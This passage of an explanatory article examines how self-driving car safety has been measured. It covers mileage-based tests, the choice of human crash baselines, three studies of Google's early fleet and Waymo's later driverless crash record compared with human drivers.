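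Old miles also count for less when driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer, when there is less bad weather. In its example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, and a thousand traffic situations handled without failure in winter count as about 120 in summer. The exact figure depends on the beliefs assumed in the paper, which also kept the software fixed. Outsiders could not begin such a calculation for Google's cars because the published totals did not separate the miles by software version.

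### Deciding the distance in advance

A company also needs to set the length of a mileage test before it knows the result. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, explained why with the example of a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The owner wanted to show with 99 percent confidence that the system would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Showing this takes about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure.

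If the system fails on, say, the 1,000th emergency, the engineers fix the fault and the repaired system has to be tested again. Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the same test from zero can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor work in general. By their calculation, the repaired system should have to pass about 5,600 emergencies. If the failure had come at the very end of the first test, about 2,000 more would be enough. If the owner may repeat the original test as often as it likes, even a bad system that nobody repairs will eventually pass.

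A car that crashes once every 100,000 miles will need to drive about 1.9 million miles, on average, to complete 300,000 in a row without a crash, by the same formula that applied to the 100-mile routes. A company that could choose which run to announce could therefore eventually report 300,000 crash-free miles without making its cars any safer.

Google's claim of August 2012 did not have this fault, because it covered every autonomous mile since 2009. Google chose when to publish the figure and had not named a target distance beforehand, but this alone wouldn't distort the calculation, since a car's chance of reaching 300,000 miles without a crash is the same whether or not anyone planned to announce it. The distortion arises when companies that have had a crash stay silent. If ten companies each drove 300,000 miles with cars exactly as safe as the average driver, there would be an 81 percent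 chance that at least one had a clean record, and the public might hear only from companies with clean records.

California could have set such a target. Smith offered his 725,000-mile figure as a statistical basis the state's DMV might consider in writing its standards, according to Stanford CIS's 2012 press report *Driverless Cars OK'd for California Roads*.

### RAND's billions of miles

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, published much larger figures in *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock. The paper used national rates for 2013 to calculate the distances needed for three kinds of claim.

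| Claim about the cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if the test has no failures (95 percent confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their failure rate is known to within 20 percent (95 percent confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 percent better than people (95 percent confidence, 80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

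A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion in about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

The top row uses the same reasoning as Smith's analysis. The mileages in the other rows are much larger because measuring a rate takes many failures. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 failures, or (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence. At one death per 92 million miles, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. Detecting a small difference takes even more driving, 215 billion miles if the cars were only 5 percent better than people.

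The mileage figures for crashes are somewhat too high. Kalra and Paddock divided the number of crashes by the number of miles, but the average crash involves 1.7 vehicles, and a test fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in. Multiplying the human rate by 1.7 cuts the required distance from 1.6 million miles to about 930,000. Google's cars had driven farther than that by the end of 2015, though not without collisions.

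Another objection, made in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), is that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance. But for a car 80 percent safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. Kalra and Paddock themselves wrote that the approximation requires more than 30 failures.

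The figure of 275 million miles also ignores everything known about a car before it takes to the road. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. If the assessor starts out only 10 percent confident, the same method requires 476 million. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test considerably, but someone has to justify the 90 percent.

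### Ways round the mileage

A company can test over fewer miles if it counts near-misses, such as Google's simulated contacts, which happen much more often than crashes. If near-misses are 100 times as common, their rate can be measured in a hundredth of the distance. With 13 contacts in 424,331 miles, the rate is still uncertain, somewhere between one per 19,000 miles and one per 61,000.

The bigger problem is estimating crash rates from near-misses. An update might prevent most near-misses by making the car brake earlier when another driver cuts in, but do nothing about a rare failure to notice a stopped truck. The near-miss rate would fall sharply while the rate of deadly crashes stayed the same. Nobody can learn the true ratio of near-misses to crashes for a new kind of driver until it has had a fair number of crashes. Zhao and colleagues made a similar objection to extrapolating the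 trend in disengagements, a method they considered useful for planning tests but unsuitable for claims about safety.

Simulation adds miles quickly, but they can't be counted like road miles. By the end of 2016, Waymo was simulating more than three million miles a day, enough to pass RAND's 275 million in about three months. Replaying a real mile a hundred times with small variations does not provide a hundred independent miles, and the simulator can't include hazards that nobody has recorded or imagined.

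A cleverer method is to simulate mostly dangerous situations, then correct for how rare they are on real roads. If a sharp cut-in occurs in 1 lane change in 10,000 on real roads but in half of the simulated ones, each crash it causes counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) tests this idea using a model of other cars based on recorded human driving. Measuring the crash rate of one simulated vehicle took about 4,000 miles instead of 47 million. The result depends on how accurately the model represents human lane changes, and it covers only lane-change crashes.

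Engineers can stage dangerous events with real cars on a closed track, and such tests are good at exposing a bad system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system this bad has a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,000 miles without a crash, so almost any realistic test will expose it. Showing that a good system is safe is much harder, because it may pass every event the engineers thought of staging and still fail on the road. In 2014 Google's car handled a staged lane closure on the same ride in which it had failed to handle real cones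 on West Middlefield Road.

Kalra and Paddock recommended methods like these as a supplement to road testing, but expected some uncertainty to remain whatever developers did. They suggested limited pilot programs, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

Waymo eventually answered much of the question by driving, but only after it removed the test driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million driverless miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million such miles and reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. A gap that large can't be luck. Deaths are much rarer, and at RAND's national rate, people would cause only about three in 270 million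 miles. Even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that the cars were less deadly than people.

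## Choosing the human drivers to compare with

Whether a self-driving car is safer than people depends on which drivers it is compared with and which of their crashes are counted. The resulting human crash rate is the *baseline*. In his 2012 essay, Smith used one crashed vehicle per 160,000 miles, which includes crashes that nobody reported to the police. He estimated that drivers reported only about half, so a baseline of *police-reported crashes*, the ones in official statistics, would be one per 320,000 miles. An average driver would then have a 39 percent chance of covering 300,000 miles without a crash, instead of 15 percent, and Google's record of August 2012 would be even weaker evidence that its cars were safer.

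Neither baseline quite fits Google's own list of collisions, which includes a passing car's mirror brushing a sensor, something few people would report to anyone. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 collisions involving cars from Waymo and other companies. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 percent of them to the police. If the same share held for the 11 collisions that Google's cars had in autonomous mode up to September 2015, only two or three would belong in a comparison with police-reported crashes.

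### How each choice moves the baseline

The table lists Smith's figures alongside those from the IIHS study and from Schoettle and Sivak's University of Michigan report, *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015).

| Human crashes counted | Per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, counting each vehicle (Smith, 2009 data) | 6.2 | 160,000 |
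| The police-reported half of these | 3.1 | 320,000 |
| Crashes the driver caused, if one driver is to blame for each (Smith's total) | 3.7 | 273,000 |
| Police-reported crashes nationwide, counting each crash once (Schoettle and Sivak, 2013 data) | 1.9 | about 530,000 |
| Police-reported crashes in four urban areas, without freeways, counting each vehicle (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 data) | 4.06 | about 246,000 |

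The lowest rate is less than a third of the highest, and much of that gap arises because some rates count crashes and others count crashed vehicles. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so a baseline that counts each crash once, as RAND's did, makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

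Correcting for unreported crashes is harder, because official records do not contain them. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) cites estimates that 15.4 to 59.7 percent of crashes go unreported. A reported rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles would mean an actual rate of 2.2 at the low end of that range and 4.7 at the high end.

Counting only the crashes a driver caused requires someone to assign blame, and Google did this for its own cars' crashes. Waymo does not publish fault, saying that it is a legal question. Liability insurance claims are a partial substitute, since insurers mostly pay them when their own customer is responsible. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million driverless miles, found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

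The same study tested whether newer cars explain the gap. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 percent for property claims and 90 percent for injury claims. This implies that drivers of newer cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims and about 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Ignoring the age of the human-driven cars therefore makes the self-driving cars look somewhat better than they should, but the error matters little when the gap is this large.

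Location matters much more. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A self-driving car with 3 per million miles would be worse than human drivers in Phoenix and better than them in San Francisco. Google's early miles were nearly all on freeways, so the fair comparison is with the human crash rate on freeways, which is lower than the national average. Google never published a freeway rate for human drivers.

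An average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drunk drivers cover 2 percent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober ones. A car that matched the average would then crash 18 percent more often than a sober driver. But a car with 82 percent fewer crashes per mile than average would still have 79 percent fewer than sober drivers.

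Waymo judges how well its cars avoid particular collisions by comparing them with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It has not turned the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, points out that most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may still seem to them less safe than their own driving.

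### The claim of October 2013

Google's own test drivers were an unusually close comparison, because they drove the same cars with the same sensors recording. At a robotics conference in Santa Clara in October 2013, Urmson said that the cars drove "more smoothly and more safely than our trained professional drivers". He based this on two analyses of hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads in California and Nevada. One found that the cars braked and accelerated significantly more sharply when a person was driving, according to Oregon Business' *Google cars drive themselves better than people do*, which quotes MIT Technology Review. The other found that the software was much better at keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

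Hard braking and close following are both reasonable things to measure. Hard braking often means that a driver noticed something late. At 65 miles an hour, a car 15 meters behind another is only half a second behind it, less time than most people need to react. PBS NewsHour reported that Urmson summed up the results as "less time in near-collision states". Using one fleet for both sides of the comparison also removed any difference in tires, brakes or instruments, which no later comparison did.

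But the news reports of the talk contain no rates, and Google kept the data and does not appear to have published the analyses. To judge the comparison, a reader would need to know how hard a stop had to be to count, how many there were and how many miles each side drove on each kind of road. New Electronics' *Google's driverless cars 'safer' than human drivers* also covered the talk, in which Urmson used the record of a rear-end collision to argue for trusting logs over eyewitnesses and said that "the data will set you free".

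The results aren't broken down by road, and differences in where people and software drove could account for the whole result. In an imaginary fleet, people and software drive equally well, and both brake hard once per 100 miles on freeways and ten times per 100 miles in town. If the software does 98 percent of its driving on freeways and the people do half of theirs there, the software will brake hard 1.2 times per 100 miles and the people 5.5 times. The software would seem more than four times as smooth without being any better. The real split probably leaned the same way, since Google said a few months later that about 99 percent of its autonomous miles were on freeways. People drove on errands and where the cars could not drive themselves, on unmapped roads and over railway crossings without signals.

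Takeovers create a worse bias. Sometimes the software failed to slow for something and the test driver had to brake hard. If Google assigned these hard stops to whoever had control, as it did with collisions, its analysis counted the software's mistakes against the drivers. Google could have avoided this by assigning the first ten seconds or so after each takeover to the software, and by comparing the software with human drivers only on the same stretches of road at similar times. The reports of the talk do not mention either step.

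The finding about following distance is probably still true. Staying behind the car ahead was one of the planner's two basic rules, and a computer does not get impatient or look at a phone. The finding about smoothness is more doubtful for city driving. Fortune (2015), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the cars had braked at even minor threats and that Google was making them drive more like people. Urmson had called them "a little more cautious than they need to be" that July.

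Inferring that the cars drove more safely because they drove more smoothly also requires evidence that the two measures predict crashes for software as they do for people. This is as hard to show for these measures as it is for near-misses.

### Three studies of the same fleet

In May 2015 Smith's Robohub post *Automated vehicle crashes* (2015) repeated his 2012 point that outsiders could not put the crashes in statistical context without knowing more about them, the testing conditions and when the drivers intervened. Google published its collision summaries and mileage a few days later, and within two years three groups of researchers had compared them with human driving.

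Schoettle and Sivak counted 11 collisions in 1,214,626 autonomous miles through September 2015, or 9.1 per million miles. The total includes two long trips by Delphi and Audi, which made up less than 1 percent of the distance. They included two collisions in which the test driver was taking over at the time, because the danger had developed while the software was driving. Without those two, the rate was 7.5 per million miles.

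For the human rate, Schoettle and Sivak began with 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. Official estimates were that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 24 percent of those with injuries went unreported, so they multiplied the reported crashes by 2.5 and 1.32 respectively. This raised the human rate to 4.1 crashes per million miles, less than half the cars' rate. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.5 to 16.3 for the cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for people, overlapped slightly, and Schoettle and Sivak concluded that the cars' true rate might still be lower than the human rate.

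That was a generous reading of the study's numbers. The human baseline of 4.1 was too low because it counted each crash once, although crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. Counting every vehicle raises the human rate to about 7.4. At that rate, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have 11 or more collisions in that distance about 3 times in 10, compared with only about 1 time in 70 at the lower rate. With this correction, the study provides almost no evidence that the cars were worse or better than human drivers.

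Google commissioned the next study, *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016). The researchers had video and motion data from the cars as well as written reports. They took their human baseline from national statistics and a "naturalistic" study, in which instruments in people's own cars record their everyday driving. The instruments capture crashes whether or not anyone reports them, and the data covered more than 34 million miles.

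Blanco and colleagues graded collisions by severity. Level 1 collisions involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, level 2 collisions caused at least $1,500 of damage, and level 3 collisions were minor contact. The self-driving cars had 8.7 collisions per million miles across all three levels. For levels 1 and 2 alone, their rate was 3.2, compared with a national rate of 4.2 after a correction for unreported crashes. In the naturalistic data, human drivers crashed more often than the cars at every level.

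The rate of 3.2 per million miles comes from about four collisions in 1.3 million miles. A fleet with the national rate of 4.2 would have four or fewer collisions over that distance more than a third of the time. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute said there was "too much uncertainty" for a strong conclusion about severe crashes, but was more confident about minor ones. The university nevertheless titled its press release *National crash rate for conventional vehicles higher than crash rate of self-driving* (2016).

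The comparison is also biased in both directions. The 4.2 figure is based on the same 1.9 crashes per million miles, so it understates how often a human driver is in a crash. But it includes unreported crashes, many of them probably minor, while the cars' 3.2 leaves out all their minor contacts.

In 2017, Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS read Google's descriptions of its collisions and counted only those that met the threshold for a police report. Google's cars had 2.19 such collisions per million miles through 2015, compared with 6.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in Mountain View. Google's rate was 64 percent lower, but it was based on only three collisions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The human rate was probably too low because Teoh and Kidd did not correct for crashes that people fail to report.

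| Study | Google collisions counted | Cars, per million miles | People, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak, 2015 | all 11 in autonomous mode or during a takeover | 9.1 | 4.1 (nationwide, with unreported crashes) |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2016 | the more severe ones, about 4 | 3.2 | 4.2 (nationwide, with unreported crashes) |
| Teoh and Kidd, 2017 | police-reportable ones, 3 | 2.19 | 6.06 (Mountain View, police-reported) |

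The studies barely disagree about the cars. The Michigan and Virginia Tech rates for all collisions, 9.1 and 8.7, are almost the same. The headlines differ because the researchers included 11, four or three of nearly the same collisions and compared them with different human drivers.

All three also averaged over two very different periods. Eight of Schoettle and Sivak's 11 collisions happened in the first nine months of 2015, when the cars drove about 280,000 autonomous miles in California. That is about 28 per million miles, compared with roughly 3 per million in all the years before. The cars had moved into city traffic, where people also have more minor collisions, and by then California required reports of every contact. Google's list may have missed some earlier minor collisions. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* also gives high rates, with one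 reported accident per 40,322 miles for the prototypes and one per 54,153 for the Lexuses, though some of those accidents may have happened with a person driving.

The studies all compared ordinary drivers with a car that had a trained person ready to correct it, so even a perfectly matched comparison would have measured the car and that person together rather than the car alone.

### The record without a test driver

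Waymo's current analysis avoids that weakness by covering only miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, which totaled 271.3 million through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human baseline of 3.77. It also reports a 95 percent lower rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, and weights the human rate by where in each county its cars drive.

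In a hypothetical county, people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that drives 80 percent of its miles downtown should be compared with a baseline of 6.8, which weights the human crash rates by where the fleet drives. If the fleet has 5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 56 percent above the plain average but 26 percent below the weighted one.

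The result holds under most changes to these choices. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the baseline falls to about 2.6 and the reduction to 74 percent. Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 percent less frequent. Whether an airbag deploys does not depend on having a passenger in the car or on a police officer's judgment. Waymo could not match the human drivers to its cars by time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

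The latest peer-reviewed version of the analysis, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The newer totals use the same methods, and Waymo publishes the crash list and the mileage by area so others can repeat the calculation.

The 2026 IIHS study is the best outside check. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports from July 2021 through December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's rate. In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data.

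The rate was 76 percent lower than the human one in Phoenix but 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site critical of car-centered planning, suggested that the gap might reflect inconsistent police reporting. The study's figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of the human crashes in police records for the San Francisco area and 29 percent in Phoenix. The true shares are unlikely to differ that much, so the police in San Francisco probably record fewer of the crashes without injuries. Arizona's lower damage threshold for a report, $300 against $1,000 in California, also contributes.

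The human injury-crash rate depends heavily on the area it covers. After Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the IIHS human rates are 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, very close to Waymo's baselines of 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS rate is 1.87, while Waymo's baseline is 6.71. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's baseline is probably the better match there, but it also produces a result more favorable to Waymo, a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. With the IIHS baseline, the reduction is still about 76 percent.

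In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepted the result "on a limited scale", but the institute wants better federal monitoring. Companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Teoh and colleagues also wrote that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a deployment "safe", because the human rate includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. This objection concerns how good a car ought to be and does not weaken the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than the people around them.

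### Whether the later record supports the early claims

Google's engineers predicted from the start that a computer could eventually drive more safely than most people, and Waymo's record supports that prediction. But the claims of 2012 and 2013 were about the cars Google had at the time, which ran different software on different hardware and had a test driver at the wheel. Those cars did most of their driving on freeways, which Waymo's analysis leaves out because its cars have driven too few miles there.

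The best evidence about the old software on its own is much less favorable. Thrun's guess of one major mistake per 50,000 freeway miles dates from the same year as Urmson's smoothness claim. The 13 simulated contacts in Google's 2015 report work out to 31 per million miles, about five times Smith's rate for all human crashes. Some of those contacts would have been too minor for a person to count as a crash, but these figures still make it hard to argue that the cars of 2013 were safer than trained drivers.

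Judging the early claims by Waymo's later success also ignores the companies that failed. Uber ended its program after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, owned by General Motors, took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In 2013 nobody could have told from a mileage total and a statement about smooth braking whether Google's program would succeed or fail.
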